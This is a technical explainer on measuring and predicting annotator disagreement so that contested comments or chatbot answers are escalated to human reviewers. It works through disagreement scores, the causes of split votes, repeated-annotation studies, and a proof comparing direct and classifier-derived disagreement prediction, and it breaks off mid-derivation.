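# Predicting Annotator Disagreement to Decide When Humans Should Review

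## How annotator disagreement becomes a signal for human review

Annotators are people who label posts, images or chatbot answers so that a machine-learning model can learn from the labels. Developers often ask several annotators to label each item, and their labels often differ on matters such as offensiveness. A common remedy is a majority vote, which leaves one label per item and discards the disagreement. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, object that this shuts out minority views. Majority voting can also make the data inconsistent, because two comments that contain the same phrase can get opposite labels when different people judge them.

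The alternative is to keep the divided votes and train a model on them. The model can then estimate how much people would disagree about a new item, and a system can use that estimate to decide whether a person should review it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* for patients whose eye photographs doctors would grade differently. A social media platform can use the same kind of estimate to decide which comments to send to a moderator.

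### From ten votes to one number

Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, includes the line "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) reports that 59% of the people who rated this comment called it toxic. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that six of ten annotators label it toxic and the other four do not. The comment's *label distribution* is then 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic.

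The ten people are a sample from some larger group. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, treat each annotator's label as a draw from a distribution that belongs to the item, and the observed shares as an estimate of that distribution. Ten votes give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a share of 0.6 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so the true share could easily be a half or three quarters. A comment is also a *contested item* only relative to a stated group, since a different group might not disagree about it at all.

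A *disagreement score* reduces the label distribution to one number. Write pₖ for the share of annotators who chose label k. Three scores are common:

- Entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures how hard it is to guess one annotator's label. For the example it is 0.97 bits, and the maximum for two labels is 1.
- The chance that two annotators differ is 1 − Σ pₖ². Here that is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48.
- Variance is the average squared distance from the mean rating. With "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, it reduces to p(1 − p), which gives 0.24.

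| Vote | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two differ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 5–5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In a small sample, it matters whether the same annotator can be picked twice. If so, the chance of disagreement here is 0.48, but for two different people among these ten, it is 0.53. Researchers often make a similar correction to the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which raises it here from 0.24 to 0.27.

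On yes/no questions the choice of score hardly matters, since all three put items in the same order. It matters on graded scales. Entropy and the chance of differing ignore distance, so a vote split between 0 and 1 counts the same as a vote split between 0 and 4. Variance takes distance into account, but it can still confuse two opposed camps with a broad scatter of opinion. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, designed the *opposition index* to pick out the camps:

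Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 0 and 1 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high. The index is 1 when half the annotators stand at each end and nobody is in between. It is 0 when one end is empty. Compare two invented items with ten ratings each:

| Ratings | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two differ | Variance | Opposition index |
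|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps: five 1s, five 3s | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Broad spread: one 0, two 1s, four 2s, two 3s, one 4 | 2.12 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

All three ordinary scores rank the broad spread as the greater disagreement, while the opposition index reverses the order. A platform that wants to find comments that split its users into hostile halves would therefore do badly with entropy alone. The opposition index also has a weakness, because it scores camps at 0 and 4 no higher than camps at 1 and 3, which are closer together.

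### From training to action

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) give an early example of the training step in *Ex Machina*. They collected at least ten judgments on each of many comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. When seven of ten annotators saw a personal attack, they could give the model the target [0.3, 0.7] instead of the majority's [0, 1]. Training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ ln ŷₖ, where y is the target and ŷ is the model's output.

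If the target for "toxic" on the six-to-four comment is 0.6, an output of 0.95 has a loss of 1.23, while an output of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. If the target is the majority label, 1, the losses are 0.05 and 0.51, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

Wulczyn and colleagues point out that the two models' outputs therefore mean different things. A model trained on shares predicts the fraction of annotators who would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would. Suppose 60% of a large population considers a comment an attack. In random samples of 100 people, more than half would call it an attack about 97% of the time. The model trained on majority labels could then correctly output 0.97, which would not reveal that 40% of people disagree.

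Suppose the share-trained model predicts that 55% of annotators would call a new comment toxic. From that prediction, the system computes a *classifier-derived score*, the chance that two annotators differ, which is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.50. Developers can instead train a model to output the score itself (*direct disagreement prediction*), or train one to predict each annotator's label and measure the spread of its predictions (an *annotator-level model*).

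The platform then sets a threshold. It might send people every comment that scores above 0.42, the score of a seven-to-three vote, or it might set a quota to match its staff, such as the most contested quarter of the queue. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, set their threshold at the top quarter of human disagreement. The new comment scores 0.50, which is above the platform's threshold, so the platform can't leave it to an automatic decision.

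The simplest option is *escalation* to one reviewer. If that reviewer comes from the same population as the annotators and sees only what they saw, the decision is one more draw from the label distribution. On the six-to-four comment, a lone reviewer would disagree with the majority 40% of the time. A panel of five that decides by majority would still do so about 32% of the time. The panel is more useful for revealing the split than for getting the answer right. Yadav accordingly treats escalation as a transfer of authority, which need not uncover any objective truth. Reviewers add more when they have information the annotators lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or a detailed policy.

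The system can also *abstain*, giving no verdict. On a platform, this still has an effect, because the comment stays up or stays hidden in the meantime. A chatbot can also *hedge* by answering while stating its uncertainty or setting out the competing views. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) similarly argue that an assistant should explain why it is uncertain, what the options are and what information would help. The right response depends on more than an item's disagreement score, because contested items are not always the ones worth escalating.

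### Divided people and unsure models

Many systems already send items to people for review when model confidence is low. But a model can have high confidence on items that annotators disagree about, and low confidence on items they agree about.

Every reader who speaks a regional dialect might recognize a comment written in it as a friendly greeting, while a model trained on little such text outputs 0.5 for "toxic". In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compare annotators' votes with the predictions of several models and call this pattern model-only disagreement. Sending the comment to a human reviewer wastes some of the reviewer's time but does little other harm.

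The comment about the functioning brain is the opposite case. The commercial model that Yadav audited gave it a 0.96 probability of being toxic, although the raters had split about six to four. Singh and Pakrashi call it "human-only disagreement" when people split but the models do not. A rule that escalates only low-confidence items would not send this comment to human review.

A single probability can hide the difference between an uncertain model and divided annotators. An output of 0.6 may mean that the model has little basis for classifying the comment, or that it has good evidence that annotators would split six to four. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%.

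The usual test of a model's probabilities can also mislead when annotators disagree. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right on about 60% of the items to which it gives 60% confidence. Baan and colleagues consider a model that perfectly predicts the share of annotators who choose each label. If annotators split six to four on every comment in a set, the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.6 each time. Measured against the majority label, its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is only 60%, so predicting the split correctly makes it look badly calibrated.

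### Why disagreement is neither aleatoric nor epistemic

Machine learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty cannot be reduced for a given input, even with more training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example is a coin flip. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Their example is someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". The odds seem the same to that person as for the coin, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

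*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) calls annotator disagreement aleatoric, which is arguably right. Even reliable and confident annotators can give the same item different labels, and collecting more labeled comments would not resolve a six-to-four split between them.

However, whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on what the input includes. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a dice roll, which is random only as long as nobody measures the relevant physical quantities. Similarly, the rest of the thread might show that the remark about the brain was a joke between friends, and annotators might then agree. Kirchhof and colleagues note that an assistant can sometimes get the missing information by asking a clarifying question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and remains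 however much of the usual kind of data is collected, but can be resolved by a single observation obtained by other means.

The standard formula also does not settle whether the disagreement is aleatoric or epistemic. It splits the entropy of a group's average prediction into two parts. The average of the predictors' individual entropies counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which reflects how much the predictors differ from one another, counts as epistemic. If the predictors are the ten annotators, each certain of their own label, the individual entropies are all 0 and the whole 0.97 bits is epistemic. If the predictors are instead ten models that all predict a 60% share, the whole 0.97 bits is aleatoric, even though the comment and the vote are the same.

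A split vote can have several causes, and a conflict of values fits worst into a scheme with two kinds of uncertainty. Wawer and Chudziak argue that a better model cannot resolve such a conflict; someone has to specify which values come first. If a platform rules that insults to a person's intelligence must come down, its moderators know what to do, but the four annotators in the minority may still think the rule is wrong. Disagreement is a fact about a group of people, and uncertainty arises only when someone has to guess at that fact. If a model predicted all ten votes perfectly, no uncertainty of either kind would remain, but the vote would still be six to four.

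### Measuring how good the guesses are

Most tests of disagreement prediction report one of two numbers. Both depend only on the order in which a model ranks items. Take five invented comments, each with ten votes, and use the chance that two annotators differ as the score:

| Comment | Vote | Observed score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6–4 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| B | 7–3 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
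| C | 9–1 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| D | 8–2 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| E | 10–0 | 0 | 0.10 |

*AUROC* is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a comment counts as contested if at least three of its ten annotators are in the minority. Then A and B are positive and C, D and E are negative, which gives six positive-negative pairs. The predictions order five of the six pairs correctly, all but B and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The result depends on the threshold. Lowering it to two makes D positive and reduces the AUROC to 0.67.

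*Rank correlation* doesn't require such a line. Spearman's version compares each comment's place in the observed order with its place in the predicted order, and ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. A and E have the same place in both orders, B and D are each off by one, and C by two. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.7.

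Neither number measures whether the predictions are the right size. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts shares of 0.1 and 0.2 for two items whose true shares are 0.4 and 0.5. The predicted variances are in the right order but far too low. How much this matters depends on how the platform chooses what to escalate. A quota uses only the order, so if reviewers had room for two of the five comments above, they would get A and C and miss B. A fixed threshold also uses the size, and a threshold of 0.42 would send them only A.

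## What repeated and clarified annotation shows about split votes

A moderator who receives a comment with a disagreement score of 0.48 knows that annotators would probably split over it, but not why. The right response depends on the reason. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among people who judge whether chatbot answers are safe: some misunderstand or botch the task, some read a vague policy differently, and some hold different values. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, add items that are unclear in themselves, often because the annotators lack context. It is useful to treat ambiguity and missing context separately, which makes five causes:

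| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news | Clarify which reading the writer meant |
| Missing context | A reply looks rude to someone who hasn't seen the comment it answers | Add the context |
| Unclear rule | A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote it | Rewrite the rule |
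| Differing values | People understand a remark the same way, but only some find it acceptable | Convene a panel |
| Carelessness | An annotator skims the comment or clicks the wrong button | Relabel the item |

People who compare two chatbot answers can also disagree over matters of taste, such as length. A remedy that doesn't fit the cause of a disagreement wastes effort. Chen and Zhang note that discussion can fail when people lack context, and that more context may not help people who are already sure of their opposing views.

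### Clarifying ambiguous sentences

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how much disagreement among annotators disappears when the ambiguity is removed. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 sentence pairs. For each pair, an annotator decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous, and these come with a rewrite for each reading.

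Nine crowdworkers reviewed each ambiguous pair in three steps. They first chose one label for the original pair. They then saw the ambiguous sentence alone with a list of candidate readings and marked the plausible ones. The list usually held two genuine readings and a distractor, which the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Finally, the workers labeled the pair again with each candidate reading in place of the ambiguous sentence.

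One pair combined the sentence about the cat with "The cat was not hit by a car". Seven of the nine workers thought the first sentence left open whether the second was true, and two saw a contradiction. All nine chose "open" when the first sentence began "I'm worried", and "contradiction" when it began "I'm sorry to share that".

Liu and colleagues measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

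κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.12 on the original pairs to 0.67 on the clarified ones. The workers accepted genuine readings 96.7% of the time and distractors 46.7% of the time. On average, 93.7% of them accepted every genuine reading of a sentence, so most people who had chosen one label could also see the reading behind another.

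The workers had just seen the readings listed when they labeled the clarified pairs, which may have helped them agree. More importantly, Liu and colleagues chose these sentences for their ambiguity, so their experiment shows that ambiguity can split a vote, but not how often it does so in ordinary data. Clarifying a contested item also produces two clear ones, and someone still has to find out which the writer meant. A chatbot can ask its user, but a moderator reviewing a comment often has no way to ask whoever wrote it.

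### Adding context or discussion

Chen and Zhang tried two remedies on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Each worker marked a range of acceptable toxicity ratings instead of a single rating. Wide ranges mean that individual workers are unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Ranges that overlap little, given their width, mean that workers disagree with one another. Ordinary votes cannot distinguish ambiguity from disagreement, because ten unsure workers can produce the same label distribution as two opposing groups of five.

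The first remedy was to show workers the preceding comment, which reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of comments. The second was to have small groups discuss their disagreements and write guidelines, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", for new workers to use. These guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the tenth of comments with the most disagreement.

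A tenth of 50 comments is only five, and scores chosen for being extreme tend to fall when remeasured. But the mismatched remedy produced no significant drop on the same comments, which suggests that the matching remedy caused part of the drop. By contrast, adding context to all 50 comments raised average disagreement by 3.5%, although this was not significant by Chen and Zhang's standard. They suggest that context may have brought out new differences over what counts as toxic. When they simulated applying the matching remedy to only the worst comments, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but again not significantly.

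### Asking for an opinion or enforcing a rule

Whether a split is a problem at all depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call annotation *descriptive* when it invites personal judgment and *prescriptive* when it asks everyone to apply one written rule. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

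| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Giving annotators the short definition worked no better than asking for their opinions, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that these annotators mostly relied on their own views. Labels collected this way are hard to interpret because the annotators neither reported their opinions freely nor applied a common rule.

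In descriptive annotation, a six-to-four vote reflects differences in people's beliefs, though some of the split may be error. In prescriptive annotation, the split is a problem to fix, because either some annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. If a model is trained to predict disagreement from personal opinions but the moderators must enforce a policy, it will send them comments that divide the public even where the policy is clear. It will also fail to send them comments that nearly everyone dislikes but the policy doesn't cover.

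Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested the effect of better instructions on one political science task. They labeled 100 texts themselves, rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and labeled the texts again. Their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. They had written the new instructions and already knew the texts, which probably helped. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with them more under the new instructions, so the clearer wording itself seems to have helped.

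Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) adds that people given precise definitions may hide their real views to give the "right" answer.

### When people disagree with themselves

In a single round of voting, a careless vote looks like a dissenting one. Asking the same person again can help tell them apart, but researchers rarely do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that report such a check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that few of the practitioners interviewed measure this consistency either, and notes that there is no agreed interval between the two rounds.

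In an experiment published in the 2025 version of their paper, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all the items. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. The two figures would be the same if everyone held the same view and strayed from it equally often. They differ by only 7.5 percentage points, so much of the disagreement between people in this sample could come from individuals labeling inconsistently.

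Results from other repeat studies are mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses on three five-point scales. When they saw a pair again, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but different people's ratings correlated only moderately on two of the scales, which suggests stable differences in standards. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts. Their scores changed most where they had first been furthest apart, and the correlation between them rose to 0.678. Relabeling alone removed much of the split, as one would expect if part of it was noise.

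Careful annotators can change their labels when they repeat a task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and did so again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels, and the changes followed a pattern. Evidently, an attentive reader can find more than one answer defensible. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), by contrast, proposes repeated items as a check on annotators' effort, on the assumption that a committed annotator seldom changes a label.

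### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated labels to estimate how people would vote if nobody wavered. They define a person's *primary label* as the one that person would give most often if they labeled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the chance that a given label differs from the primary one. On a yes/no question, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so the share of repeated labels that change is

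r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Their main data set has 1.8 million online comments that people rated for toxicity, including about 100,000 repeated labels. Among comments for which 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", people changed their answer 29.1% of the time, so f is 0.176. The observed share p mixes unflipped and flipped labels, p = (1 − f)p\* + f(1 − p\*), where p\* is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". Solving for p\* gives

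p\* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with a six-to-four vote, this is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. Gordon and colleagues give 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% noise for this example, which is nearly the same ratio. The chance that two people differ falls from 0.48 to 0.45, so the comment is still almost as contested as before.

This stable difference is much larger than the one Abercrombie and colleagues found. One possible reason is the interval between the first and repeated annotations. The toxicity data set's repeats served as attention checks, and people may have remembered their first answers, whereas Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks. They also cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval grew.

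Gordon and colleagues then tested classifiers against individuals' estimated primary labels instead of the majority label. The AUROC of a real toxicity classifier fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer, and so scored 1 against the majority label, reached only 0.734. Without the correction for flips it would have reached 0.697, so on this estimate noise accounts for only a small part of the loss. Disagreement mattered much less for recognizing objects in photographs, where the hypothetical classifier agreed with 91.1% of individual labels.

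Gordon and colleagues' upper limit of 0.734 for any classifier is too low for AUROC, because their hypothetical classifier outputs only yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher. Their correction is also rough. In a check on comments that the same person had labeled at least three times, it closed about 36% of the gap between the AUROC from single labels and the AUROC from each person's most frequent label. A second way of estimating f, which needs no repeated labels, raises the limit from 0.734 to 0.806.

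### Whose disagreement counts

A split vote can be stable for reasons other than a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, and fitted a small set of rules to each person's ratings. Some people consistently marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Gordon and colleagues' method would count this misunderstanding as genuine disagreement because these people's ratings were consistent.

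Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or any other trait causes such differences, and a group's majority view does not predict what each member thinks.

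This is why it matters which group a disagreement score describes. Suppose that 90% of one group and 10% of another would call a response unsafe. If all the annotators come from the same group, the chance that two of them differ is 0.18. If half come from each, it is 0.50. A platform with a threshold of 0.42 would escalate the response only in the second case, because of whom it recruited. Recruitment also affects the remedy, since a panel drawn from one group would have little to discuss.

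### Why a single item is hard to diagnose

Most of this evidence concerns sets of items rather than individual ones. Gordon and colleagues, for instance, apply one flip rate to all comments with similar votes. At a flip rate of 0.176, ten people whose primary labels split eight to two would produce a six-to-four vote about 22% of the time, and no one could tell from that vote which labels had flipped.

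Abercrombie and colleagues tried to identify why annotators disagreed on individual items. They expected annotators to disagree with one another on both subjective and ambiguous items, but to contradict their own earlier labels only on ambiguous ones. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications had no significant relationship to the measured agreement. The two also often classified items differently, with a kappa of only 0.26 on offensive language. The experiment had only 50 items per task, so a larger one might find a relationship.

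Asking annotators for their reasons may be more informative. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label. But *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that on about 13% of items, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently, so an item can be ambiguous even when the vote is unanimous. Oesterling and colleagues caution that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. They also point out that the causes of disagreement overlap. For example, a policy that a chatbot should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but clarifying it requires choosing between competing values.

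The most direct way to test why annotators split on a single comment is to apply a remedy and ask again. For example, a platform could show the whole thread to new annotators from the same pool. If the new annotators agreed, missing context would be the likely cause of the split. If they still disagreed, only one of the five causes would become less likely. The test also requires another round of votes for every comment.

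## The mathematics of predicting disagreement directly or through a classifier

Annotators who can read a whole thread may agree about a comment that would divide people who saw it alone. A model that receives only the comment has to estimate how much those annotators would disagree. Raghu and colleagues proved that, in this situation, predicting disagreement directly is right on average, while a score derived from a classifier tends to be too high.

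Suppose an invented reply, "You're unbelievable", appears equally often in two kinds of thread. Every annotator calls it toxic when it follows a quarrel, and none does when it congratulates a friend. The annotators of each thread all agree, so the true disagreement score, the chance that two annotators differ, is 0 in both. But half of all labels for the reply are "toxic", so a classifier that receives only the reply outputs a probability of 0.5. The disagreement score computed from that output is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the highest possible on a yes/no question. A model trained directly on the disagreement scores predicts 0, because every score in its training data is 0.

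The direct prediction that people will agree about each copy of the reply is correct. Automating the decision on that basis would still be a mistake, because the system can't determine which verdict they will agree on.

### The proof

Write O for everything the annotators see, x for the part that the model receives, and p(O) for the label distribution among annotators who see O. U is the disagreement score. The model has to estimate U(p(O)) from x alone. With unlimited data and ideal training, the two methods give:

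Direct(x) = E[U(p(O)) | x]

Classifier(x) = U(E[p(O) | x])

E[… | x] is the average over all cases with the same x. The direct method scores each case and then averages the scores. The classifier averages the label distributions, and the system then scores that average.

The first half of the proof uses the law of total expectation: the average of group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. If each prediction is the average true score among cases with the same x, the predictions must average out to the overall true score:

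E[Direct(x)] = E[E[U(p(O)) | x]] = E[U(p(O))]

The second half requires U to be *concave*, which means that the score of a mixture is at least the average of the scores of its parts. Entropy, variance and the chance that two annotators differ are all concave. Jensen's inequality extends the property from two parts to any number:

U(E[p(O) | x]) ≥ E[U(p(O)) | x]

The left side is the classifier-derived score and the right side is the direct prediction, so the classifier-derived score is never lower than the direct prediction.

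Raghu and colleagues also work out the size of the bias. For the chance that two annotators differ, it is

Classifier(x) − Direct(x) = Σ (E[pₖ² | x] − E[pₖ | x]²) = Σ Var(pₖ | x)

because the mean of a square minus the square of the mean is a variance. In the example, the share of annotators who say "toxic" is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a variance of 0.25. The share who say "not toxic" has the same variance, and the two add up to the bias of 0.5.

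For graded ratings, let cₖ be the numerical value of grade k. The variance of the ratings is

U = Σ cₖ² pₖ − (Σ cₖ pₖ)²

In the first term of this formula, the paper's main text squares the shares instead of the grades. This appears to be a mistake, because the printed version would give 0 for any split of the votes on a yes/no question coded as 0 and 1. The proof in the appendix uses the standard form, which makes the bias equal to the variance of the mean rating across the cases with the same x.

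Hidden information therefore biases this score only if it changes the mean rating. Suppose that in one context everyone rates a comment 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, while in an equally common context half the annotators choose 0 and half choose 4. The mean is 2 in both contexts, and the variances are 0 and 4, which average 2. When the contexts are pooled, a quarter of the ratings are 0, half are 2 and a quarter are 4, so the variance is also 2. Raghu and colleagues state that the inequality is strict whenever the hidden information changes the label distribution. This is true for entropy and for the chance that two annotators differ, but not for variance.

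The theorem doesn't apply to the opposition index because the index isn't concave, so an index computed from a classifier's output can be too low or too high. In the same example, the true values are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but the mixture's index is only 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. If everyone chose 0 in one context and 4 in the other, the mixture's index would be 1, although the true value would be 0 in both contexts.

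### When the bias changes the ranking

A bias that was the same for every item would not change the order of comments in a review queue. Raghu and colleagues give an example in which the bias destroys the ranking. Each number comes from one of two overlapping bell curves, chosen with equal probability. The curves are centered on −1 and 1, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The label records which curve produced the number, but the model receives only the number's distance from 0.

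A number near 0 could easily have come from either curve, while one far from 0 almost certainly came from the nearer curve. The scores below are the chance that two labels differ:

| Distance from 0 | Chance that the nearer curve produced it | True score | Direct | Classifier-derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

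The direct method is exact because 2 and −2 have the same score. The classifier cannot distinguish them, so it gives each curve a probability of 0.5 at every distance, and its ranking is no better than guessing.

The difference was smaller with trained neural networks and more complicated mixtures of bell curves. For five curves in three dimensions, the direct method had an AUROC of 0.746 and the classifier method had 0.691. For four curves in ten dimensions, the scores were 0.634 and 0.560.

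In another test, Raghu and colleagues hid nothing from the models. They took images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They blurred each image at one of four levels, from none to severe, and simulated three annotators. Each label was certain to be correct on a sharp image, and had a 92%, 68% or 52% chance of being correct as the blur increased. The models had to predict whether the three labels would differ:

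| Images | Classifier-derived AUROC | Direct AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.758 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.853 |

Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover this test, and they take the result as a sign that the direct method has wider benefits. But the test favored the direct model, which only had to recognize blur, while the classifier had to recognize the digit or object and also learn how often people get it wrong. A perfect classifier would have ranked the images just as well, since the chance of a correct label falls with every level of blur. The gap therefore shows which task was easier for these networks to learn. Disagreement about a comment seldom has a cue as obvious as blur.

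The direct models in these experiments were trained to predict whether the disagreement score passed a threshold, whereas the theorem describes predicting the score itself. Raghu and colleagues chose such yes/no targets for their medical images after early attempts to predict the raw score performed poorly. The first half of the proof still applies to a yes/no target, but the second half does not, because a threshold isn't a concave function.

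### When the model and the annotators read the same text

In content moderation, annotators often see exactly the text that the model receives. Then O and x are the same, and each x has only one label distribution, p(x). Averaging over a single distribution changes nothing, so both methods give U(p(x)) and the bias is 0. With good enough models, the two methods should perform equally well. The evidence fits this so far. Raghu and colleagues found an advantage for direct prediction on retinal photographs, where doctors had information that the model lacked, while Zhang and Çöltekin found the two methods about equally good on text.

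A weak model, however, may be calibrated and still average over inputs that it fails to distinguish, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) points out. Information that the model receives but can't use has the same effect as information it never received.

Suppose that a classifier can't distinguish greetings from insults in a regional dialect, although every reader can. It outputs 0.5 for both, so the classifier-derived score is again 0.5 when the true score is 0. A direct model with the same weakness could still learn that readers agree about such comments. This suggests that direct prediction could have an advantage on text when models are weak, and lose it as they improve. However, two models trained on different targets won't necessarily confuse the same inputs, so we can't use the theorem to predict which of two imperfect models will do better.

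A data set with one label per item can't reveal this kind of error. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues consider X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show a need for a cast and the rest clearly show no need. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are yes in both situations. With two independent labels per scan, half the pairs differ in the first situation and none do in the second.

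Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per item are enough to estimate the average of 4p(1 − p), which is twice the chance that two annotators differ on a yes/no question. Estimating entropy takes more labels per item, and the number grows with the desired precision.

Johnson and colleagues use pairs to measure what a model is missing. They train it to predict one annotator's label and then a second annotator's label given the first. If the first label improves the prediction of the second, the model didn't know the item's label distribution. For the label "toxic", they calculate

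V = P(first is toxic) × [P(second is toxic | first is toxic) − P(first is toxic)]

For "You're unbelievable", the first probability is 0.5. Given one "toxic" label, the model can predict the second with certainty, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This is the variance in Raghu and colleagues' bias formula. Subtracting it twice, once for each label, corrects the classifier-derived score from 0.5 to 0. The corrected score equals the model's predicted chance that the two labels differ, so a classifier trained on pairs can avoid the bias if it is calibrated on them.

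### How few labels distort the score

The theorem compares predictions with the true label distribution, but a data set often has only three to five labels per item. With so few, the observed score is too low on average. To see why, pick two of an item's n labels at random, allowing the same one twice. With probability 1/n, both picks are the same label, which can't disagree with itself. Otherwise they come from two different annotators, who differ with the true probability. The expected score is therefore

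E[observed score] = (1 − 1/n) × true score

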